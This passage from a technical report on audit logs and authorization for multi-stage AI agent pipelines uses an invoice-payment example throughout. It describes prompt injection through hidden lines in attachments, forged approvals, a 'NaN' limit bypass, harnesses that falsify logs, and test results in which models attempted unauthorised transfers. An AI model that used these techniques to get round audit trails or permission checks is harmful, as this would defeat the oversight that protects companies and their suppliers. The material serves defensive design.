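The chain doesn't show when entries have been removed from the end of the log. If somebody deletes PAY's entry, the entries for READ, MATCH and APPROVE still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the final event because no later entry contained that event's hash.

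An operator who controls the whole log can also rewrite it from any point and recompute every later hash. Signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key. The operator could also keep two versions and show one to the bank and the other to the supplier. In the same test, the chain detected none of these forks, because each version was internally consistent.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In a constructed case from Zhao, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check but shows three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao proves that this gap is unavoidable for any log the audited party writes alone. The same log could result from a history in which it is complete or from one in which the agent also sent an unapproved email without recording it. An auditor who sees only the log can't tell which history is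 real, and so can't conclude that a person approved every email.

The code that runs an agent's tools, called the harness, usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of one coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify the log in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

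An audit record can be missing tool calls even if no one tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

### Merkle trees and outside anchors

To prevent later rewriting, the company can regularly give somebody else a fingerprint of the log. A Merkle tree produces one fingerprint for a whole batch of records. With a, b, c and d as the hashes of the records for READ, MATCH, APPROVE and PAY, the fingerprint, called the root, is

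M = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

Changing any record changes the root. The tree also lets the company prove that one record belongs to the batch without disclosing the rest. For PAY's record, the company gives the auditor that record, the hash c and the combined hash H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root the company gave out earlier. The number of extra hashes grows with log₂ N, where N is the number of records in the batch, so a batch of 1,024 records needs ten.

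Anchoring means storing the root where the operator can't change it. This could be a timestamping service, a public append-only log, a blockchain or an outside auditor's computer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still leaves everyone trusting the operator. In the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, each anchored value also covers the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap:

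Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

With blockchain anchoring, this system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the test. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain may be justified when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. They say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. For invoice 44, sending the root to the company's auditor every few minutes would probably be enough.

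Anchoring still only partly protects the records. An attacker can change anything written since the last anchor. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of records. Anchoring also preserves entries that were false when they were written.

Finding events that nobody logged takes a second record from a different writer. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, which logged its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They compared ledger and log in both directions, under rules they had fixed before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. (The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls also matched the ledger exactly, which is useful if nobody trusts the operator to keep the ledger.)

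The bank already keeps a second record of PAY's transfers. The company can compare its log with the bank statement, and a transfer that appears in only one of them is equally suspicious whichever one it is missing from. MATCH has no such outside record, but the purchase order database can keep its own log of queries.

### The state-transfer experiment

Shah and Kathrotia provide the most detailed test of what a record needs. They argue that many failures happen when the harness transfers information, and they write a record for each of eight kinds of transfer.

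| Transfer | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result enters the prompt | The result contains hidden instructions |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and saved memories | A rule is only advice that no code enforces |
| Compaction | The harness shortens a long conversation | The summary drops a limit the user set |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | The agent saves an outsider's unverified text |
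| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | A claim loses the note about its source |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | The agent exceeds its authority |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | The model's server keeps text from the abandoned attempt |
| Delegation | An agent gives work to another agent | The second agent gets too much authority |

A fixed chain like the invoice pipeline mostly involves observations, context assembly, actions and handovers between stages. An agent that works for days may go through all eight.

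Shah and Kathrotia built a version of this logging in Python and ran it on 240 multi-step runs. Half contained no fault. The other half had 20 runs with each of six kinds of fault:

- an injected instruction with a forged source
- a limit lost in compaction
- a memory that lost its source restrictions
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old text on the model's server
- a violation by a sub-agent

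They then checked how often each kind of log revealed that something was wrong and which step had caused it.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on normal runs | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records, with some model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

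The tracing spans caused false alarms because they did not record approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked unauthorised. Ordinary code missed ten faults, all in summaries where rewording had removed a limit. A model added to compare the meaning found eight of them.

Next, they removed one group of fields at a time from the full record:

| Fields removed | Responsible step found | Drop |
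|---|---|---|
| Hashes and labels that link inputs to outputs | 48.3% | 50.0 points |
| Approvals and saved-state identifiers | 65.0% | 33.3 points |
| Comparisons from before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 15.0 points |

These drops closely follow the design of the test, which had 20 runs for each kind of fault. Out of 120 faulty runs, the number of correct answers fell by 60, 40 and 18. The first drop equals the runs for three kinds of fault, the second equals the runs for two, and the third equals the runs for one, minus the two faults that the full record also missed. You would expect this pattern if identifying each kind of fault required one particular group of fields.

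Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record and the faults, so the full record's high score is not surprising. The experiment shows that their record contains enough to trace the failures they anticipated, and that a plain list of tool calls usually doesn't. It can't show how often the record would reveal the cause of an unanticipated failure, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method needs broader testing on live systems.

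The records are small and quick to write. Over 20,000 recorded transfers, the average size was 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. Writing one took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, except for compaction, which took 81.6. These times exclude any model checks, which are much slower. If invoice 44 needs a dozen records, they take up about 6 kilobytes. Agents that operate a screen can need far more storage, because a thousand archived screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

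### Who approved the model and the policy

PAY's record shows that the stage ran under policy version 43, but not who replaced version 42 or who approved the model. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log for this kind of decision. It covers a model's whole life, from choosing and training it to deploying and monitoring it. Besides technical events, people enter three kinds of decision:

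- an approval, for example of a model version for deployment
- a waiver, which permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or scope
- an attestation, such as a statement that the evaluation was complete

The record of each decision includes its owner, the reasons and any conditions. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version was running, with which settings, and who had approved them.

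The shared format has fields for the actor, model, dataset and deployment, but none for the principal, purpose or permit of a single action, so the two logs complement each other. If APPROVE starts accepting bad invoices, its step records identify the model version, and the lifecycle log shows who deployed that version and on what evidence.

Ojewale and colleagues have released a small Python library that writes such a log as a hash chain, though they haven't tested it with real auditors. They write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but Bindschaedler and colleagues' test shows that replaying can detect shortening only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of entries.

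### OpenTelemetry traces

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. A trace is made up of spans, each describing one operation and how long it took. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common field names for agents. As of April 2026, the span for calling an agent could include the agent's name and version, the conversation, the number of tokens, the model requested, and the model that replied. That last field is a convenient source for the model version in PAY's record.

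None of the listed fields identifies the principal, the purpose, the policy rule or the permit. Tracing systems may also keep only a sample of spans, which is fine for finding slow steps but leaves gaps in an audit log.

The conventions are also still changing. Version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow, according to Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved the conventions for generative AI to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they were still marked "Development" in August and had no official release. For now, a company could send its audit records through the same tracing system, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest, but it would have to define the missing fields itself and turn off sampling for those records.

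### Full text or hashes

Recording the full text of every prompt and result would make investigations easier, but it would also collect supplier emails, confidential prices and the clerk's daily work in one place. OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default and warns that this text is likely to contain personal data.

A hash reveals much less, and it still lets the company prove later that a saved attachment is the one READ opened. But the company can't recover the attachment from the hash if nobody saved a copy.

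Hashes also hide short values poorly. Anyone who has the hash of an amount up to 5,000 euros can hash every possible amount in moments and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key. The account number in PAY's record needs a keyed hash for the same reason.

A reasonable compromise is to keep hashes in the chain and store the full text separately, encrypted. In the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, each record's text has its own key. An auditor who needs three records out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the others. This restriction holds only while the company chooses what to disclose, because each batch also has a key that opens every record in it.

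Access to the audit records should follow the labels on the data. Someone investigating a late payment needs PAY's records but not the prices in MATCH's, and a log viewer that shows both to everyone undoes the separation between the stages. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging access to the logs and warn against using the logs to watch employees. An AI tool that analyses the logs needs the same protection as READ, since it might follow the hidden line in the saved attachment.

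Deleting old records is a problem because a missing entry looks like tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted text after the retention period but never deletes the entry. The chain covers only a fingerprint of the text, so it still passes verification, and the company can still prove that it made the decision. Deleting a record's key is not enough if the company computes that key from a batch key, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

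The company also has to decide whether to keep the models' explanations. For example, APPROVE's model might write that it accepted invoice 44 because the amount matched the purchase order. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a model's reasoning out of their records, partly because its form changes between models and because some providers may forbid logging it. Keeping it can still help an investigator find leads, as long as the record marks it as the model's own output.

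Such an explanation is easy to overrate. Dai and colleagues had three models read agents' logs and identify which evidence in them rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An explanation can also be wrong because the model received false data. In another of their tests, a harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the ledger of the model's messages also contained the false results. Only the separate record of how each program had ended revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

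For invoice 44, the records from READ and MATCH can show whether the two amounts matched, but not that APPROVE's model accepted the invoice because of the match. A hidden line in the attachment could have produced the same decision and the same explanation.

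## What current agent platforms provide

A company that wants to process invoices in separate stages can buy part of the system. Amazon and Microsoft both sell services that give agents their own identities, and Amazon's can also check each tool call against written rules. The table shows how much of the design AWS, Amazon's cloud division, provides in its products, as documented in late 2026.

| Need | Built in | What the developer must add |
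|---|---|---|
| Stage identity | Agent identities, and roles with their own permissions | A separate identity and role for each stage |
| Stage policy | Checks on each tool call and its arguments | The rules, and the details of the current job |
| Purpose | No dedicated field in the rules for tool calls | A token claim with the purpose, and rules that test it |
| Record | A log of policy decisions, plus general logs and traces | Data labels, hashes of inputs and outputs, and the final effect |

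### Amazon's layers of identity

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends attaching different limits to different identities:

- The service identity is the role an agent's program runs under. Broad limits belong here, including a permission boundary, which is a ceiling that holds even if someone later loosens the role's policy.
- The transaction identity covers a single call to an agent. Limits for that operation belong here, in temporary credentials with a session policy and session tags.
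- The user identity belongs to the person the agent acts for. It travels as claims in a token, and the service that holds the data checks them.

A fourth identity names the agent in the company's directory.

For MATCH, the developer would create a role that can read every supplier's purchase orders. When the clerk starts the job for invoice 44, the orchestrator requests temporary credentials for that role and attaches a narrower session policy. If the purchase orders are files in Amazon's storage service, the policy could be:

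```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::purchase-orders/supplier-9/*"
  }]
}
```

MATCH can then do only what both the role and the session policy allow, so it can't open supplier 8's prices. The orchestrator can also add tags with the job number and the purpose "check invoice".

AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. PAY's permission should expire after ten minutes, so its session policy also needs a condition on the current time. A session policy controls only requests to AWS services, so it can determine whether PAY may call the function that contacts the bank, but not how much money that function sends.

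### Rules for each tool call

AgentCore Gateway, an Amazon service that sits between agents and their tools, can check the amount. Its policy feature runs outside the agent's code and became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS explains that once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything except what the rules permit.

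The rules use a language called Cedar. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds below $500. A rule for PAY could follow the same pattern:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___submit_transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(gateway identifier)"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("stage") &&
  principal.getTag("stage") == "PAY" &&
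  principal.hasTag("purpose") &&
  principal.getTag("purpose") == "pay_invoice" &&
  principal.hasTag("supplier") &&
  principal.getTag("supplier") == context.input.supplier &&
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 500000
};
```

The tags come from claims in PAY's token, so the rule doesn't have to change for every supplier. But the developer has to build the logic that makes the company's authorization server issue a token with the right stage, purpose and supplier for each job.

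According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, such a rule can test only the caller, the tool and the tool's input. It can't test a data label, so it can't detect that an account number came from an attachment. The tags also exist only for callers that log in with OAuth. If PAY logs in with an Amazon role, the rule can match only the role's identifier, not session tags set by the orchestrator.

A bigger problem is that each gateway has a single execution role, which needs access to everything its tools require. If MATCH and PAY share a gateway, that role may reach both the purchase orders and the bank, much like the original shared account. AWS advises setting up separate outbound authentication for each tool. For a payment system, separate gateways for MATCH and PAY would be safer still.

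According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the gateway automatically logs each decision, and developers can add code that runs before or after every tool call. That code could write the missing parts of PAY's record, such as the input hashes and the bank's reference.

### Rules about earlier calls

A basic Cedar rule evaluates one request in isolation. AWS has added a language called Dogwood for rules that depend on earlier events. According to AWS, Dogwood rules can require a previous event, or count and sum events, within a session.

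One example from AWS permits a transfer only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the same account number. This is close to what PAY needs, but if the lookup accepts any account number, a misled model could look up the attacker's account and then pay it. A lookup that takes a supplier number and returns the account on file would be safer.

A limit's effect also depends on its wording. InfoQ (2026) reports an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up the bank's responses allows all three because no response has arrived yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. The tools that can mathematically analyse ordinary Cedar policies also do not work with Dogwood rules.

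AWS specifies that the developer must generate the session ID and send it with every request. A new ID starts with an empty history, so the orchestrator should generate and send the ID, and a per-session limit can't replace a count of transfers across all jobs.

### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID focuses on identity. A company could give each of the four stages its own agent identity. According to Microsoft's guide, an administrator can view each identity's owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs.

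An agent identity's credentials, though, belong to a shared template called a blueprint. Microsoft notes that OAuth permissions granted to the blueprint also pass to the agent identities under it. Compass Security (2026), a security company that examined the service, warns that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to affect all of those identities. PAY should have its own blueprint, because if it shares one with READ, their separation may depend on one secret.

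Entra grants access through roles, group memberships and OAuth permissions. These can stop READ from accessing the payment service, but that service still has to check the payee and amount itself.

According to Microsoft, the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface that READ might use to open the supplier's email, don't distinguish agents from other identities. They record an agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as a user, so an investigator has to combine these entries with the sign-in logs to find out which ones came from agents.

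### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Tools that communicate over the web should follow its rules, and tools that run as local programs get their credentials from their environment. So if READ and PAY run in the same environment, READ could also have the bank credentials.

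The rules are stricter for web connections. An agent's program must name the tool server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server and may not pass on the tokens it receives. If READ stole MATCH's token for the purchase order server, READ couldn't use it at the bank server.

Permissions can grow during a job, however. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the standard response is to ask for a new token with

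new permissions = old permissions ∪ permissions for this request.

Step-up authorization gives an agent more permissions during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation says long tasks may need this as new information arrives. It suits an open-ended assistant, but it is the opposite of attenuation, which reduces permissions. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an error without checking whether the request was legitimate. In the invoice pipeline, the authorization server should have a fixed maximum set of permissions for each stage. MCP also allows a program acting on its own behalf to stop when it is refused access, which suits a fixed chain better than step-up authorization.

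The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a web header. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post says gateways can authorise requests from these headers without reading the body. A gateway that checks only the tool's name can keep READ from calling the transfer tool, but it can't tell whether PAY is sending the money to supplier 9. The Model Context Protocol's latest changes also let a tool's developer copy chosen arguments into headers, which would let the gateway check the supplier number.

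The same release removed sessions from the protocol. The post recommends that servers needing to keep information between calls issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back. When the handle is for a job number or an approval, ordinary code should pass it back instead, because a misled model could return the handle for a different invoice.

### What agent frameworks check by default

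Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop of model calls and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit that found a gap in three of these toolkits. The audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), examined the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none of them checked by default whether the particular values in a call were authorised. For example, a framework might confirm that an account number is text, but not that the account belongs to the right supplier. Developers could add human approval in LangChain and LlamaIndex, but it wasn't on by default. Stripe's toolkit could also restrict the type of action and the reach of its access key. Mellafe Zuvic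 did not examine any further checks on Stripe's own servers.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system. A separate checker called ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on an approved list.

ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, but an earlier version refused an amount only if it was greater than the limit. An attacker could bypass that check by entering "NaN" ("not a number"), which is never greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit.

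How much the gap matters depends partly on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A company that processes thousands of invoices has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model. However, some flagship models also did badly, and the scenarios came from one researcher.

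The audit covered code versions published by June 2026, so it doesn't show whether later releases have changed. Shah and Kathrotia described the gap as current in November, but they did not repeat the audit. Another November study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), found that 12 configurations, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, lacked a different check and passed tool descriptions to the model without validating them. A developer can test the argument check by submitting a transfer to the wrong account in a test system and seeing whether it runs.

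### Gateways for model traffic

Some companies also route all their model calls through a central gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which uses Envoy, a common program for directing network traffic. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day.

If the invoice pipeline used this gateway, every prompt and reply would pass through it. The gateway could block models the company hasn't approved, enforce a budget, and remove personal data from prompts before they leave the company. It records the caller, model, number of tokens and cost of each call, and can report which tools a model called.

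Suppose the hidden line in the attachment gets READ's model to request a transfer. The gateway could record that the model called the transfer tool, but not whether the enforcement point refused the call or the bank sent the money, because either would happen after the model's reply had left the gateway. PayPal has a separate system for controlling tools. In October 2026, Sasidharan and colleagues still planned to bring tool calls, among other things, under the same entry point.

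Programs that act for a signed-in user can label their requests with a workflow and a run, which would help match the gateway's records to the invoice job's. These labels never grant permissions, so a purpose stored in one would help an investigator but wouldn't restrict what a stage can do.

Records can also disappear without an attack. PayPal's gateway first kept usage events in a queue in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a program shut down. The team moved the record to Envoy's access log, which also covers interrupted and rejected requests, although a crash can still lose the last few seconds of records.

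### The work of keeping rules current

Even a ready-made service takes work to set up. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* says developers must add three permissions by hand to a gateway created with Amazon's command-line tool. Without them, the gateway denies every call, even those the rules allow. AWS recommends starting in a mode that logs decisions without blocking anything, but developers may not notice that one of the permissions is missing until enforcement begins.

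Building a gateway from scratch is a much larger job. PayPal's model gateway, including its control and identity services, has roughly 52,000 lines of code and another 35,000 lines of tests. The gateway does far more than an invoice pipeline needs, but it doesn't include the separate system for tools.

Amazon's service can help developers write the rules by translating ordinary language into Cedar, but they still have to test the result, as with Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's translations. Another Amazon tool suggests permissions based on what a role has used before. It could leave out permissions for a rare but legitimate task, such as handling a credit note, or include access that the stage used but never needed. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter.

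Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software to enforce them.

Rules that do run will sometimes block legitimate work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a checker called Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. The invoice pipeline makes about six calls per job, so at that rate, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal would be

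1 − 0.988⁶ ≈ 7%,

or about 14 jobs in every 200. Aegis scans for signs of risk, so PAY's short list of permitted values might cause fewer mistakes. Incomplete records can make things much worse. In another study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, general-purpose rules flagged 29.3% of normal runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

Each refusal needs someone responsible for deciding whether the request or the rule is wrong. PayPal's system prevents people from approving their own requests for higher spending limits and can tie an approval to the exact change the reviewer saw.

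People asked to review every doubtful action may approve requests without reading them. Careless reading could explain many of the approvals in Yan's study, but the study didn't measure it. MCP lets a tool pause to ask for confirmation, but the agent's program sends back the answer, so the tool can't verify that the program asked anyone. For invoice 44, the budget holder should see the supplier, account and amount from the company's own records and send the approval directly to the enforcement point.

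## How far separate permissions stop misuse from spreading

With separate permissions, a hijacked READ can't contact the bank directly. But it can still pass data to MATCH, which passes data to APPROVE. APPROVE then passes its decision to PAY, which can contact the bank. The value of the separation therefore depends on what a hijacked READ can make the later stages do.

### Direct and indirect reach

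In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover what the program can do to things it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. Suppose Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read the file but still lacks permission.

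In a pipeline, the direct reach of a stage is everything it has permission to use. Its indirect reach is everything it can cause later stages to do. To calculate both, draw a graph with a node for each stage and an arrow wherever one stage may send data to another. If P(s) is the set of resources that stage s may use, then

direct reach of s = P(s)

total reach of s ⊆ the union of P(t) over s and every stage t that the arrows lead to from s.

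The invoice pipeline has five resources (the mailbox, purchase orders, approval record, bank connection and outgoing mail) and four stages connected by three arrows, READ → MATCH → APPROVE → PAY. The table shows how many resources each stage can reach.

| Stage | Shared account | Separate permissions, direct reach | Separate permissions, total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 5 | 1 | Up to 5 |
| MATCH | 5 | 1 | Up to 4 |
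| APPROVE | 5 | 1 | Up to 3 |
| PAY | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 20 | 5 | Up to 14 |

Separate permissions reduce direct reach from 20 to 5, but total reach falls only to 14. For READ, the stage most exposed to attackers, total reach doesn't fall at all.

The total is an upper bound because it assumes that each stage can make later stages do anything they have permission to do. Miller and Shapiro note that a bound of this kind can give only "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'". Here, it shows that PAY can no longer access the purchase orders, but that READ may be able to influence the bank. The bound can be tightened where a program's behavior is known. Nobody can predict what PAY's model will do with bad input, but PAY's enforcement point follows fixed rules. Under those rules, the most that READ can cause at the bank is one transfer of up to 5,000 euros to the account on file for supplier 9. With the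 shared account, READ could send any amount to anyone.

Most of the protection against indirect reach comes from the rules on PAY's arguments. A policy that allowed PAY to make transfers without restricting the arguments would leave READ with almost as much influence as before.

Extra arrows also increase total reach. If all four stages can read and write a store that persists between jobs, each can influence all the others, and the total goes back to 20. Letting agents ask each other for help creates similar paths. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that reads text messages receives one telling it to have another agent uninstall Slack. The first agent can't uninstall anything, but it can forward the request to one that can.

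### A pipeline with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues tested whether rules at the last stage contain a compromise at an earlier stage. In their pipeline, a Researcher retrieves information, a Validator reviews the request and an Executor acts on a test database of 1,000 email headers. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds each, which gave 72 unsafe and 108 safe trials for each setup.

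When authorization was on, the Executor acted only if it had a signed, single-use token for the task and a policy check showed that the action was permitted. The check ran in separate code that did not read anything the Researcher had retrieved.

In the first of two attacks, the experimenters replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the real signing key. In the second, the Validator still worked, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval.

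| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks executed | Review bypassed on unsafe tasks | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | None | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 0 of 108 |
| Replaced Validator | Authorization | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 0 of 108 |
| Forged approval | None | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 64 of 108 (59.3%) |
| Forged approval | Authorization | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 53 of 108 (49.1%) |
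| Forged approval | Authorization and a filter | 0 of 72 | 3 of 72 (4.2%) | 8 of 108 (7.4%) |

Authorization did nothing to repair the replaced Validator, which went on approving unsafe tasks in every trial. The Executor just stopped acting on those approvals. (The 100% bypass rate is not a finding about models, because the replacement routine never called one.)

Safin and colleagues tested the two parts of the authorization separately, using one seed. The policy check alone gave the same results as both parts together, while the signed token alone gave the same results as no protection. The token didn't help because the attacker in the experiment held the signing key and could sign anything. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test this.

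In the invoice pipeline, an attacker who controls APPROVE likewise gets its signature for free, which leaves PAY's own policy as the protection.

The zeros in the table should be interpreted cautiously. The first policy copied the labels the researchers used to grade the trials, so it could hardly fail. The researchers then wrote a second policy without using the labels, as a short list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe task ran. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the second policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. As in Hagverdiyev's replay experiment, enforcing a correct list in code should produce zeros.

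In these tasks, the action and resource were also enough to tell what was safe. They would not reveal that an invoice was for goods that never arrived, so a compromised APPROVE stage could still get one paid.

The forged approval never got an unsafe task through, but it made the Validator so strict that it blocked about half of the legitimate ones. Authorization can only refuse more requests, so it didn't cause the drop from 64 to 53 blocked tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap. An attacker could use a forged approval to delay a company's payments, and separate permissions don't prevent this.

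A filter between the Researcher and the Validator helped much more. The filter was one extra call to the same model, told to remove any claim that somebody had already approved the task. Blocked safe tasks fell from 53 to 8. The Validator also approved three unsafe tasks, perhaps because the filter had removed an obvious sign of tampering, but the policy check stopped all three. The forged approvals were easy to spot, so a subtler one might get past the filter. These results come from one model in one pipeline, and the share of safe tasks blocked varied a lot between seeds.

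### Harm from steps that are each permitted

A strict policy can allow every step of a harmful sequence if each request is checked separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation local if the request itself reveals it, for example when a payment names a banned payee. A violation is cumulative if the request looks harmless until someone compares it with what happened earlier. The leak of supplier 8's prices through PAY's email notice is cumulative, so someone who checks only the recipient before approving the email would miss it.

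Vulnerabilities that involve more than one tool seem to be common in practice. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) automatically tested 20 popular agent applications and found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, of which 302 (82.7%) needed more than one tool. It looks for dangerous content that passes between tools, so the share among all vulnerabilities may be lower. Still, checking each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities it found.

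Enforcing rules against such combinations requires keeping track of what has already happened. Data labels are one way to do this. Another is the composition algorithm from Schneider and colleagues, which bans outside messages once a session contains confidential data. *Bounded Agents* tracks actions instead. Its policy lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential files and sending data outside. The enforcement point records each type of action an agent has used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Longer forbidden sequences cover data that moves indirectly, for example through a file that the agent writes first.

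The evaluation tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, so the results did not depend on whether a model fell for the attack. On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. On a second benchmark, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action still worked, because there was no combination of actions to forbid.

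The list of pairs also has to be complete. In the evaluation, removing one pair let 39.9% of the data thefts succeed again. Task completion in ordinary use also fell by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person approved high-impact actions.

*Bounded Agents* keeps a separate history for each session, so an attack split across two sessions gets through. A pipeline that deliberately runs its stages in separate sessions is exposed to this attack unless the enforcement point keeps one history for the whole job. But a job-wide ban on sending email after reading confidential data would block every notice to supplier 9. Data labels with a narrow exception for release avoid blocking those notices.

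### Violations that no single run shows

A history of the job is enough to enforce many of these rules. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 60 times under a rule about what the user had consented to disclose. In 22 runs, the agent broke the rule by combining actions that were each permitted. A guard that tracked the combination eliminated these violations, while one that only compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference.

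Some violations can't be seen even in a complete history. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday if the user's Monday appointment is a confidential interview, and Wednesday if it is an ordinary meeting. Either offer is allowed because the user is free on both days, but the choice of day reveals something about the Monday appointment.

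The invoice pipeline could leak information in a similar way. Suppose the company lets MATCH's model suggest any payment date within 30 days, and the model picks an early date for supplier 9 whenever supplier 8 charges more. Every date is permitted, but supplier 9 could learn from the payment date whether its competitor charges more.

The rule that the model breaks compares two runs, t and t′. In simplified form, it requires that

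if public(t) = public(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then output(t) = output(t′).

Here "public" means the openly known inputs, "allowed" means the confidential information that the purpose permits the output to depend on, and "output" means what the outsider sees. The rule compares runs, so any single run satisfies it, because a run always matches itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time therefore either raises false alarms or detects none of these violations. Using a better model doesn't remove this limitation. In one such case, nine language models almost always approved the individual actions, then flagged the problem when they were shown both runs together.

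The company could test for the leak by running the same invoice with different prices for supplier 8 and comparing the payment dates. Because a model's output varies by chance, the test would take many runs and give only statistical evidence. Having ordinary code set the date would be easier.

### Errors that grow along the chain

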